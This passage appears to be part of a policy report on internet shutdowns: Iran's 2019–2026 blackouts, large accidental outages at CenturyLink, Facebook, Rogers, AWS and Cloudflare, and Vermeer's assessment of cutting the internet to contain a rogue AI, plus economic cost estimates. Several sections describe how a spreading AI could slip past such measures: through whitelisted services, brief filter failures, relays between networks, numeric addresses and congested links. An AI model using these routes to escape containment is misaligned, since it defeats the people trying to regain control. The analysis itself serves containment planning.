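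In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran's authorities relied mainly on withdrawing routes. IODA, a Georgia Tech project that measures internet outages, found large differences in how and when each provider disconnected (*A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*). Disconnecting the providers one at a time took more than 24 hours, according to a later report that Lantern summarises. Most Iranians could still use the domestic network. The blackout began on 16 November, and OONI's *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019) reports that access was gradually returning by the 21st.

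By June 2025, when Iran was at war with Israel, the authorities could block traffic without withdrawing routes. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traces the blocking to a central gateway at the border. Equipment at such a gateway uses deep packet inspection, which means that it reads the contents of packets as well as their addresses. Aceto and colleagues explain how Iran's system normally works:

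- If a user looks up a forbidden site, the system answers the DNS query with a false address that leads to a block page.
- If the user makes an encrypted connection, the system reads the site's name in the opening message and sends a forged reset, which makes the two ends hang up.
- It selectively drops traffic sent by UDP, a simple way of sending packets that many virtual private networks (VPNs) use.

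In a full shutdown, the same gateway can discard nearly all traffic. The routes stay up, so the country looks normal to anyone monitoring only routing, which is why researchers called the 2025 shutdown a "stealth blackout". Aceto and colleagues estimated that international traffic fell by about 90 per cent, and Filterwatch by as much as 97 per cent at the lowest point. Reports of how long the shutdown lasted range from two and a half days to two weeks, apparently because some count only the strictest phase. The domestic network stayed up, and many people got around the blocks with VPNs, which send encrypted traffic through a server abroad.

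Filtering also makes whitelisting possible, which means blocking everything except approved users or services. A government needs control of every international gateway, equipment that can sort a whole country's traffic, and a way to recognise approved users, such as special SIM cards or fixed IP addresses. It must also leave its internet routes in place. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) points out that Egypt became completely unreachable when it withdrew its routes in 2011, whereas Iran can give chosen people full access while denying it to everyone else.

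### The shutdown of January 2026

Protests over living costs began in Iran in late December 2025, and local internet disruptions followed almost immediately. In parts of Tehran and other cities, phones showed a connection but apps would not load. Aceto and colleagues noticed that human traffic from Iran fell in the first days of January while the share from bots rose. They think poor connections made people give up but had little effect on automated programs. If so, throttling a network in an AI emergency could drive the public offline while the AI system kept working.

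The Supreme National Security Council then ordered TIC to start a nationwide shutdown, according to a longer Filterwatch report. The shutdown took effect in two steps on 8 January.

At 15:12 local time, TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Within minutes, Iranian networks were announcing 98.5 per cent less IPv6 space. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 normally carries less than 1 per cent of the data going into Iran, according to Madory. Cloudflare put its share of human-generated traffic at about 12 per cent, but most devices fall back on the older system, IPv4, when IPv6 fails.

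At 20:00, IPv4 traffic began to fall, and by 22:15 it had almost stopped. Yet Iranian networks still announced about 98 per cent of their IPv4 space, so packets from abroad could follow valid routes to the edge of Iran's network, where they were discarded. At 22:30 TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, and from every network it exchanges traffic with for free. Aceto and colleagues mention a drop of about 12 per cent in visible IPv4 blocks at that point, far too small to explain the near-total loss of traffic.

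Reports that Iran withdrew its internet routes and reports that it kept them are both right, because the former describe IPv6 and the latter IPv4. Filterwatch argues that the authorities removed IPv6 first because their inspection equipment handles it badly, and removing it would push everyone onto IPv4, which they could control. That is plausible, though no Iranian official seems to have confirmed it. A filter that covers only one address system leaves the other open, so anyone who plans to filter a country's traffic has to deal with both.

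### What "3 per cent" measured

IODA sends pings, small messages that most devices answer automatically, to about 4.2 million address blocks around the world at least once every ten minutes and records which networks respond. During the shutdown, Iran's responsiveness fell to about 3 per cent. Accounts of the shutdown often describe this as connectivity falling to 3 per cent, but the figure covers only responses to pings.

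The 3 per cent figure is based on replies to pings that IODA sends from outside Iran. It does not measure the share of Iranians who were online or the share of traffic that survived. Cloudflare measured traffic at less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. IODA suggests that the remaining replies could be an artefact of its method, or could come from whitelisted users or government equipment at the border. The pings also cannot show whether one Iranian network can reach another, although the longer Filterwatch report treats the figure as a measure of domestic connectivity.

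It is less certain what happened to the domestic network, because measuring it would require people inside Iran to run tests at considerable personal risk. Filterwatch and IODA both report that it went down on 8 January, along with the "white SIM cards" that give officials and loyalists unrestricted access. Most telephone service failed too. Project Ainita, a group that tracks Iran's internet, took this as a sign of haste, because the domestic network and the white SIM cards had survived the June 2025 shutdown. But the longer Filterwatch report also describes domestic infrastructure that "stayed operational" and allowed a messaging app to serve hundreds of thousands of people. The most likely explanation is that most of the domestic network failed at first and parts of it survived or soon came back.

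Some people stayed connected to the outside world. The state-aligned news agencies Fars and Tasnim posted on foreign platforms throughout, and a government adviser gave video interviews to international broadcasters. Universities got several hours of access on 9 January through IPM's separate connection. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to TIC's own network rise and fall with the time of day, probably because whitelisted users were reaching the internet through it.

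The authorities first restored the services most useful to themselves. Text messages returned from about 15 January, domestic apps by the 17th and Google Search by the 18th. On 25 and 26 January they opened and closed international access several times a day, as if adjusting the filters. Lasting recovery started on the 27th, 19 days after the cut. By 12 February, traffic had reached 58.9 per cent of its earlier level.

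Internet access continued only through a whitelist. Merchants who wanted full access through the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. For the general public, the approved services included Gmail, the software platform GitHub and ChatGPT. Approving these services makes sense for keeping an economy going, but an AI agent could also use them to fetch code, send messages or get help from another model.

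### Satellites, VPNs and other leaks

A Starlink dish exchanges data directly with satellites, so its traffic never passes through a national operator or gateway. A government can stop it by making the company switch off service in the country or by jamming the signal with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works only within range of the jammer, so covering a whole country takes a lot of equipment.

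Iran never managed to make Starlink disable its terminals in the country. In November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, urged Norway, which shares responsibility for Starlink's ITU registration, to have the company do so. The board cannot enforce such requests, and the service continued. *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), written for an Iranian opposition group, reports that Iran was still pressing its demand in October 2026, when it summoned Norway's ambassador.

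Iran had to rely on jamming and police work to block Starlink. Activists had helped to smuggle about 50,000 terminals into the country since 2022. Reports of heavy jamming began on 11 January, and in some areas up to 80 per cent of packets were lost at times. Aceto and colleagues found that Starlink suffered less or not at all elsewhere. Officials also searched homes in Tehran for dishes, and owners risked prison or worse. Filterwatch reports that terminals inside Iran still connected thousands of people, partly because owners shared them. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing Starlink as cut out.

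VPNs and similar tools did much worse, because they need some ordinary connection to start from. Aceto and colleagues conclude that a strict whitelist defeats almost every tool that depends on the local internet, although Filterwatch heard of a few proxies with minor success. The tools recovered as soon as the authorities loosened the block. Madory (2026) reports in *Internet and Airstrikes* that Psiphon, a circumvention tool, passed four million daily users during the partial restoration. OONI, which measures censorship, found Psiphon blocked in its tests during the same period. Both findings can be true, because Psiphon switches between several ways of connecting, so a test may fail where a persistent user gets through.

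Other people sent messages without using the internet. Noghteha, an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January.

Bitcoin data suggest that some activities need very little bandwidth. During Iran's next shutdown, which began in February, Bitcoin activity recovered from roughly 20 per cent of its baseline to more than 75 per cent while internet traffic stayed below 1 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The data do not show who was transacting, and whitelisted businesses may account for much of the activity. Still, they suggest that lost traffic is a poor measure of lost contacts. Video makes up much of normal traffic, so a cut can remove 99 per cent of the data and still leave plenty of capacity for payments, commands and stolen passwords.

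### Iran for the rest of 2026

Iran's second shutdown of the year began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC, and some of the rest stopped at 11:47. Iran again kept its IPv4 routes, but traffic stayed below 1 per cent of normal for most of the next three months.

This time Iran had its whitelist ready. Madory (2026) found in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that by April the surviving traffic was orders of magnitude greater than in the worst ten days of January, and still growing. State-backed operators had started selling selected customers "Internet Pro" SIM cards with unfiltered access, and some approved users shared their connections with others. Whitelisted traffic dropped on 15 March, the day of a reported crackdown on approved users.

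The filters could also fail. On 12 March, routing at a major Iranian operator became unstable and internet service came back for about 40 minutes. Madory suspects that the fault temporarily removed the block. An equipment fault may reconnect a country that relies on filtering, which would not happen if the country had withdrawn its routes. Forty minutes would be long enough for a worm that doubles every few seconds to spread, or for a waiting AI system to send a prepared message.

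Since 11 January, Iran's state-owned Pars Oil and Gas Company had been taking its own network offline every night, withdrawing its routes at about 17:00 and re-announcing them at 08:00. An operator of critical equipment can do this without waiting for a national order.

The authorities began restoring access on 26 May, after 88 days. Cloudflare found that traffic reached 40 per cent of its 2026 peak that day, and that 91.6 per cent of web requests came from Tehran. Traffic later rose to 90 per cent of its pre-shutdown level before settling at about 59 per cent. IPv6 was still almost entirely absent when restoration began, more than four months after TIC withdrew it.

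In June, users in Iran told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that Instagram and TikTok were still very hard to reach, even with a VPN. Severe slowdowns returned in August, when one user complained that only people with Internet Pro could connect, at ten times the cost, according to Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026). Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* reports that by September the authorities had restored access to its level before the latest restrictions, and that the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, argued that filtering weakened national security because it drove so many people to VPNs. But on 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published on a site hostile to the government, still described higher prices, restricted connections and a black market in VPNs.

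The temporary measure outlasted both emergencies that had justified it. A whitelist built for an AI emergency could be just as hard to remove, because whitelists give the government a lasting means of control and approved users a privilege they may want to keep.

### How far the methods transfer

Private ownership alone is not much of an obstacle. MTN and Airtel, which helped carry out Uganda's shutdown, are private multinationals, and Vodafone's Egyptian company was among the providers that went offline in 2011. The number of companies matters more. Four providers accounted for most of Egypt's connections, fewer than ten served Afghanistan, and Iran routes nearly all its traffic through TIC. In 2019, Iran had to disconnect its providers separately, which took more than a day, compared with a little over two hours through the central gateway in 2026.

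The United States has thousands of autonomous systems, and several European countries have hundreds. Large technology companies there also own private international links. No country with networks like these has tried to disconnect itself, so nobody knows how long it would take, but Iran's experience in 2019 suggests it would take more than a day even if operators cooperated. A company might also contest the order in court or object to the government's method. Even in Iran, the head of the mobile operator Irancell lost his job after a disagreement over the technical methods of the January shutdown.

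Filtering would be the hardest method for other governments to copy, because they can't improvise it. Iran's version depends on a chokepoint and on inspection equipment that took years to build. Most democracies have neither, so in an emergency they would have to withdraw routes or tell operators to switch customers off. Like Afghanistan, they would then struggle to keep hospitals and incident responders online while disconnecting everyone else. They could prepare a smaller whitelist, for instance by giving essential services separate connections, but would need to test it before a crisis.

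Some democracies have an advantage in cutting off satellite service. The United States can deal directly with SpaceX, an American company, whereas Iran had to track down individual dishes.

A border cut leaves connections inside the country working, so it would also achieve less in a country with many large data centres than in Iran, where the shutdowns separated users from services that mostly run abroad.

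The table compares the main cases. Governments rarely publish when they ordered a shutdown, so times are counted from the first measured drop in connectivity unless otherwise stated. Observers measured the remaining connectivity in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Method | Time to take effect | Remaining connectivity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Route withdrawal | 20 minutes for most routes; 1.3 hours to reach 176 blocks | 6% of address blocks | 5.5 days |
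| Iran, November 2019 | Mostly route withdrawal, provider by provider | Over 24 hours | Domestic network and limited foreign access | About 5 days before gradual restoration |
| Iran, September–October 2022 | Nightly mobile cuts | No figure published | Fixed lines | About 100 hours over 13 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Gateway filtering and whitelisting | No figure published | 3–10% of international traffic; domestic network | 2.5 to 4 days at its strictest |
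| Russia, 2025–2026 | Regional mobile cuts, later with a whitelist | Varied by region | Fixed lines and approved Russian services | Hours to weeks at a time |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Operators disconnected fibre and phones; routes withdrawn | About 2 hours; two-thirds of IPv4 blocks gone in 20 minutes | Eight IPv4 blocks; under 5% response to pings | About 47 hours |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Order to mobile operators | At the deadline in the order | Close to zero; 1 of 72 Gbit/s at the exchange point | 4 days to partial and 13 to full restoration |
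| Iran, January 2026 | IPv6 withdrawal, then IPv4 filtering | 2.25 hours for IPv4; 7 hours counting IPv6 | Under 1% of traffic; about 3% response to pings | About 10 days near-total; 19 to lasting recovery |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Filtering with a growing whitelist | Most traffic at once; some of the rest after 4.7 hours | Under 1% of traffic | 88 days |

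## Major routing outages, and whether the whole internet could be switched off

No government has tried to disconnect a country with thousands of separate networks, but engineers have taken some of the world's largest networks offline by mistake. These accidents show how quickly a large network can fail, how long repairs take and how much of the internet keeps working. They also provide some measurements for judging the idea of containing a rogue AI by switching off the internet everywhere.

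### CenturyLink in August 2020

CenturyLink, which had bought the carrier Level 3, ran one of the largest backbone networks in the world. In August 2020 a customer asked it to block traffic from one internet address. CenturyLink made the change with flowspec, an extension of BGP that sends filtering rules to every router in a network almost at once. Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* reports that the rule contained wildcards instead of the address, and that the filters meant to catch such errors failed.

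The faulty rule stopped CenturyLink's routers from maintaining their BGP sessions, the standing connections routers use to exchange routes. The routers probably got stuck in a loop. A router would receive the rule, drop its sessions and lose the rule with them. It would then reconnect, work down the list of rules again and drop its sessions when it reached the faulty one.

*August 30th 2020*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2020), dates the first errors to 10:03 UTC. Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* reports that the number of address blocks CenturyLink was announcing fell by 87 per cent, from 13,478 at 9:56 to 1,691 at 10:11.

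Engineers needed about four hours to find the cause. They identified the rule at about 14:00 and blocked it at 14:14, according to BTW Media's account of CenturyLink's formal report. Most traffic was back by about 14:30, but the company's incident log, copied to the Outages mailing list (2020), shows alarms still clearing at 15:31. Prince suspects that a flood of routing updates made it hard for the engineers to log in to their routers. CenturyLink did not mention this in its updates to customers.

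CenturyLink's customers also had trouble moving their traffic off the broken network. When they withdrew their routes, CenturyLink kept announcing them, so traffic kept flowing into a network that discarded it. Schmidt (2020) complained to fellow network operators in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues* that the formal report ignored this defect, which he considered the most important. The carrier NTT stopped exchanging traffic with CenturyLink about three hours into the outage. Another carrier, Telia, disconnected an hour later at CenturyLink's request, apparently to reduce the number of updates its routers had to handle.

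Yet global traffic fell by only 3.5 per cent, and nearly all of the drop came from CenturyLink's own internet subscribers in the United States. Cloudflare's systems moved traffic to other carriers in 48 cities within eight minutes, which cut its connection errors to about a quarter of their peak. Many of the remaining errors came from sites that had no other carrier. The video-call service GoToMeeting brought a backup carrier online and had little disruption, while the restaurant-booking site OpenTable lost traffic for the whole outage.

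The failure of one of the world's biggest carriers would therefore do almost nothing to contain an AI system. If losing 3.5 per cent of traffic also reduced the AI's contacts by 3.5 per cent, an AI that had been doubling its copies every 60 minutes would take 62 minutes instead.

### Facebook and Rogers lose their repair tools

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command to measure spare capacity on the company's backbone, the private fibre network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. According to Facebook (2021), an auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

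A safety feature then took Facebook off the public internet. The company's DNS servers are in smaller facilities, and they withdraw their own BGP routes if they can't reach a data centre, because that normally indicates a local fault. With the backbone down, none of them could reach a data centre, so they all withdrew their routes. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) reports a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and Facebook's names stopped resolving about ten minutes later.

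The domain names worked again at 21:20, after five and a half hours. ThousandEyes, the monitoring company where Medina and Kesavan worked, says the disruption lasted more than seven hours, perhaps because the apps took longer to recover.

The engineers had lost both their usual access to the data centres and the out-of-band network, a separate connection that operators keep for emergencies. Losing DNS also broke many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures designed to stop intruders slowed them down.

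Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, had a worse version of the same problem on 8 July 2022. Partway through a seven-phase upgrade, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, the machines at the centre of the network. The routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that Rogers had first rated the upgrade high risk. After the early phases went well, an algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, so nobody had to test it in a laboratory or get senior approval.

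Rogers's mobile phones and fixed lines shared the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls. The outage lasted 26 hours. Rogers took about 14 of those hours to find the cause, because the network its engineers used to manage the routers ran through the routers that had crashed. The engineers couldn't read the error logs remotely, and they had made several other changes that night, so they didn't know which one to reverse. Their phones also ran on Rogers, so the company had to send them SIM cards from competing operators.

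Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency staff backup service from other companies. A government planning a network cut would need to check whether every affected operator had done the same. If not, the order could lock out the people meant to carry out the next step.

### The cloud failures of autumn 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, interfered with each other. The program updates the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One copy was running late and applied an old list of addresses. The other then deleted that list as out of date, leaving the record for northern Virginia empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says that software trying to reach the database through this record began to fail immediately, at 23:48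 Pacific time.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes, but they had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could fix the rest. They restored the DNS record in just over two and a half hours. Full recovery took fourteen and a half hours because the outage had started a second failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no procedure for this, so the engineers restricted incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

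Rented machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage. A rogue AI on one of them would have kept running and lost access only to services that relied on the missing record. The outage may also have made such an AI harder to stop. When a physical server lost contact with the management system, AWS could not change the state of any rented machine on that server until it restored contact. A customer who tried to shut down an agent through the normal controls might have had to wait.

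Cloudflare failed twice in the following weeks. On 18 November, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The larger file exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that handles web traffic, according to a summary of the company's post-mortem (Stas in Ops, 2025). Errors spread within minutes. ThousandEyes (2025) found that the network connections still worked but the servers were failing to process requests.

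Accounts of the recovery time differ. In a later post, Cloudflare (2025) describes about two hours and ten minutes of significant failures, while Stas in Ops puts the main recovery at 14:30 UTC, just over three hours after the start, and full recovery at 17:06.

The second failure, on 5 December, affected 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network and lasted 25 minutes. Cyber Daily reports that Cloudflare had sent a configuration change to its whole network at once, and ended the outage by reversing it. AWS publishes a summary of each of its major failures, and in July 2026 the October outage was still the latest on the list.

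| Outage | Triggering change | Time to loss of service | Time to recovery | Repair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink, August 2020 | Filtering rule with wildcards | Minutes | 4.5 hours for most traffic, 5.5 for the rest | Possibly impaired |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Command that disconnected the backbone | About 10 minutes | 5.5 hours; over 7 by another count | Normal and emergency access lost |
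| Rogers, July 2022 | Deleted filter | Minutes | 26 hours | Management network and staff phones lost |
| AWS, October 2025 | Emptied DNS record | Immediate | 2.6 hours for DNS, 14.5 for all main services | Some internal tools impaired |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file | Minutes | 2 to 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 for the rest | No loss reported |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Configuration change sent everywhere | Not reported | 25 minutes | No loss reported |

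These networks failed much faster than Iran's was shut down in 2019, when the authorities disconnected providers one at a time. In each accident, a single company controlled the equipment and its automated systems spread the damage. A government order could work that quickly only if it went to a company that can make the change centrally.

Operators are also trying to prevent any single change from doing so much damage again. Rogers has put overload limits on its core routers, AWS is limiting how much capacity one automatic system can remove, and Cloudflare has a programme called "Fail Small". The same safeguards would slow a deliberate shutdown unless operators built in a way to override them. An override would be a serious security risk, because an attacker or the rogue AI might be able to use it.

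### Withdrawing the backbone's routes

Vermeer examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice. He assumes an emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens catastrophe. He considers three methods, which a government could combine: halting routing between the largest networks, disabling the root of DNS, and physically disconnecting exchange points and cables.

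The largest networks, known as Tier 1 carriers, can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. Vermeer thinks that if every Tier 1 carrier withdrew all its routes at once, nearly the entire internet would probably become unreachable.

This would contain a rogue AI only if three assumptions hold. The US government must be able to take control of all or nearly all the Tier 1 carriers at the same time, the carriers must then be able to stop routing quickly, and the AI must be unable to find useful routes through smaller or private networks.

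The first assumption fails without foreign help, since Vermeer believes most of these carriers are outside the United States. There is no official list of them, although a government could make a good guess from rankings of how many networks each carrier serves. Controlling only the American carriers might isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

An international agreement could solve the problem of control, but traffic could still take alternative routes. Two networks that connect directly at an exchange point don't need a Tier 1 carrier to reach each other, and neither do companies joined by private fibre. Vermeer adds that a sophisticated AI might set up new routes through systems it controlled. A simple route of this kind would not require control of a router, because an ordinary computer connected to two networks can relay messages between them.

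The 2020 CenturyLink outage doesn't show how much traffic would survive a global withdrawal. Most traffic took another path, but much of it moved to other Tier 1 carriers, which would also be gone in a global withdrawal. The largest carriers mattered a great deal in the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, but those used a map from 2001, and direct connections have since become much more common. "Nearly the entire internet" is therefore probably too strong a prediction about traffic, even if most pairs of distant networks could no longer reach each other.

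Vermeer writes that making every address unreachable would also require all of the approximately 200,000 autonomous systems to withdraw their routes. That figure is too high, since public routing tables show roughly 80,000, but no government could coordinate that many networks either.

Vermeer also considers the central certificate system behind BGPsec, a security extension to BGP, as a possible point of control. Using it this way would affect only networks that run BGPsec, and hardly any do. In a 2022 survey of network operators who had signed up to a routing-security initiative, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec.

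Automatic defences would also work against a shutdown. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change in routing, and Vermeer expects some networks to reverse or filter it automatically. Cloudflare's systems began rerouting within seconds of CenturyLink's failure. Automatic systems can't distinguish an emergency order from a mistake, so a government would have to warn operators in advance, and the warning might also reach the AI.

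### Disabling the DNS root

Vermeer considers the DNS root an easier target. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate the root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and three of those nine are part of the federal government. The other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

All 12 root server operators would still have to act at nearly the same time and apply the change to every copy of their servers. A resolver that gets no answer from one root server tries another, so a single operator that refused could keep much of the system working.

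Even a complete shutdown of the root would take effect slowly, because resolvers store answers they have already received. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would probably fail after a day. This can be roughly checked against the root's settings, which let resolvers keep the addresses of the .com and .org servers for two days. If resolvers had fetched those addresses at random times, about half of the stored copies would expire on the first day and the rest on the second.

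Resolvers that verify the digital signatures on DNS answers would fail sooner, since one of the records they need from the root lasts only a day. Other resolvers would work for longer, either because their administrators keep a full copy of the root's file or because they reuse expired answers when they can't get new ones. One day is therefore a reasonable estimate of when about half of lookups would fail, though some would still work after that. Almost nothing would happen in the first hour, while a fast-spreading AI was still making its first few copies.

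The method also depends on the AI needing domain names. Vermeer doubts that it would, arguing that DNS solves a human problem and that a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

The accidents suggest that he is only partly right. Software depends on names too, because the addresses behind large services change constantly. AWS services such as DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records to keep up with these changes, and when one of those records was emptied, AWS's own machines lost access to the database when its customers did. A rogue AI that relied on commercial cloud services would gradually lose many of them, but copies that had already exchanged numerical addresses could keep communicating as long as those addresses stayed valid.

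A DNS shutdown could easily hamper the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself, because they would be less well prepared for it. Facebook's engineers lost many of their tools when they lost DNS, and few hospitals, ministries or security teams keep a list of the numerical addresses they would need.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection is harder to get around, because software can't route traffic over an unplugged cable. But Vermeer believes that complete disconnection would be physically impossible on any useful timescale. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, and nearly every country would have to agree.

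The number of sites depends on what counts as an exchange point. PeeringDB, a directory of network connections, lists more than 1,000 with at least two connected networks, compared with the Internet Society's count of 1,500. Large exchange points have many redundant connections and facilities, so there may be no central piece of equipment to switch off. Shutting down the undersea cables would be a separate task.

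Even if governments managed to close every exchange point and cable, traffic could still cross private links between companies. Connections within each country would still work, and satellites would link the continents. Vermeer concludes that closing all the exchange points would probably slow global traffic but not stop it.

The owners of private links and satellites could in principle join the shutdown. There are far fewer satellite operators than exchange points, and governments could at least order them to disconnect. Private links would be harder to shut down because no public register lists them all, so a planner would not know which were still open. The remaining connections might carry only a tiny share of normal traffic, but that could be enough for copies of the AI to coordinate.

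Vermeer suggests that physical disconnection would become realistic only if companies significantly rebuilt their infrastructure so they could disconnect it promptly. That would take years and would create a new target for attackers, as would an override of the safeguards against outages.

### The case for cutting only the largest hubs

A partial shutdown might still be useful. Vermeer argues that disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, together with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt "a significant majority of Internet traffic". He thinks this could seriously impede an AI trying to spread and coordinate worldwide, though he writes that it's unclear whether the plan would achieve its purpose.

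The argument depends on how concentrated the internet is. A few exchange points, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer also cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

That estimate is a decade old, and it covers all traffic through the county's data centres, not just the traffic through its exchange points. Closing the exchange points would leave private links inside and between those buildings working. The estimate therefore shows that a lot of traffic meets in one place, but not how much would be lost if the exchange points closed.

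When CenturyLink, one of the largest networks in the world, failed, 96.5 per cent of global traffic continued, which suggests that the internet can do without any single hub. However, the traffic got through because other carriers had room for it. Cloudflare's systems checked each carrier's spare capacity before moving traffic, to avoid overloading the alternatives and causing further failures. If 20 hubs disappeared together, the remaining carriers would probably be overloaded, and much of the world would have a slow and unreliable connection.

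How much this would hinder a rogue AI depends on what it needs to send. Copying a terabyte of weights between continents at 10 Gbit/s takes 13 minutes. If congestion cut the speed by 90 per cent, the transfer would take about two hours, and a 99 per cent cut would stretch it to about 22 hours. The longer delay would be valuable if responders knew where the weights were going and could isolate the destination in time. Copying within a region might not slow down at all, because the traffic might never pass through a major hub.

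It would do little about commands either, because short messages get through a congested network eventually.

The United States also can't decide on the hub plan alone, because four of the five largest exchange points that Vermeer names are in other countries. But the plan needs far fewer participants than a full shutdown, which would require nearly all countries to agree. It is more realistic for a small group of governments and exchange operators to prepare together. They would have to accept in advance that the plan would slow the AI's spread between continents but wouldn't stop the copies already running.

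### Restarting the internet

The outages also suggest that a global shutdown would be hard to reverse. When a large system comes back, everything that depends on it tries to reconnect at once. During Facebook's outage, repeated attempts by apps and users to connect sent DNS resolvers around the world 30 times as many queries as usual, according to Martinho and Strickx. At AWS, the rush to reconnect caused a failure that outlasted the original fault by hours.

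Electricity also limits how quickly services can be restored. Facebook reports that power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and that a sudden return to normal could have put the electrical systems at risk. The company brought its services back gradually, drawing on drills in which it had taken whole regions offline. It had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone, and nobody has ever rehearsed restarting the internet.

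Facebook, Rogers and the others repaired their networks while the rest of the internet was working. Rogers borrowed SIM cards from its competitors, and CenturyLink could ask Telia to disconnect from it. After a global shutdown, every operator would be trying to recover at the same time, and many would have to wait for a neighbouring network to recover first. The 26 hours Rogers needed is better treated as an optimistic figure for some networks than as a worst case.

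## What a network shutdown costs

Published estimates of the cost of a day without the internet range from about 0.03 per cent to about 35 per cent of a country's daily output. Most of the gap arises because the estimators counted different losses. A government considering a shutdown therefore needs to know which losses its estimate includes.

### Multiplying output by a digital share

The most widely used method starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and takes the part that comes from the digital economy:

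cost = (GDP ÷ 365) × days offline × digital share × (1 + m)

The multiplier m adds losses elsewhere in the economy. West (2016) used this method in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, with m set at 1.54. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplied by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. By this method, a week without internet in the United States would cost $54.1 billion, about 15 per cent of a week's output.

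Both the digital share and the multiplier are doubtful. West took most digital shares from a consultancy's count of internet spending and investment. Such a count can include shoes ordered online that the customer might buy in a shop later instead, and miss a car repair that falls through because the garage can't order a part. The multiplier comes from a 2009 study's estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. Some of those jobs, such as delivering online orders, may already be in the digital share, so the formula can count them twice. The estimate is also of little use for a one-day shutdown, since internet workers who are briefly offline still pay for local services such as haircuts.

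West lists several things the formula omits, including lost tax revenue, lower productivity and damage to business confidence. Adding lost tax revenue would count the same loss twice, because tax comes out of the output already counted as lost.

The monitoring group NetBlocks turned this method into an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which it says produces "rough estimates". For G20 countries, the tool raises the digital shares by 10 per cent a year. Compounded from 2016, the consultancy's 5.4 per cent for the United States would reach 14 per cent in 2026, whether or not the economy had changed that much. Statista's *Cost of internet shutdowns* lists the tool's 2019 estimates as $7.3 billion a day for the United States and $61 million a day for Iran.

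### Working backwards from growth

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, starts from research on how much economies gain from better connections and assumes that a shutdown reverses the gain. One study it draws on found that 10 per cent more fixed lines was associated with about 0.9 per cent more output. Deloitte estimates that a shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. In its example of a country with 60 million people, the loss is 1.9 per cent of daily GDP.

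Deloitte warns that this estimate may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the research measured growth over years. But it could also be too low, because a shop that gained only a few customers when it first accepted card payments may now lose most of its sales if the card terminal stops working.

Throttling connections could slow the copying of model weights, but severe throttling could cost nearly as much as a full shutdown. Deloitte estimates that halving connection speeds would cost only 0.15 per cent of daily GDP. Throttling a 1 Gbit/s line to 1 Mbit/s would remove 99.9 per cent of its speed, and Deloitte notes that services may become unusable below a certain speed.

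Internet Society (2025) describes the statistical method behind its NetLoss calculator. Governments often order shutdowns during unrest, which itself damages the economy, so a simple comparison would overstate the shutdown's cost. To account for this, NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment change with the predicted shutdowns. In its worked example, a ten-day total shutdown in India costs about $83 million, or 0.03 per cent of output over those ten days.

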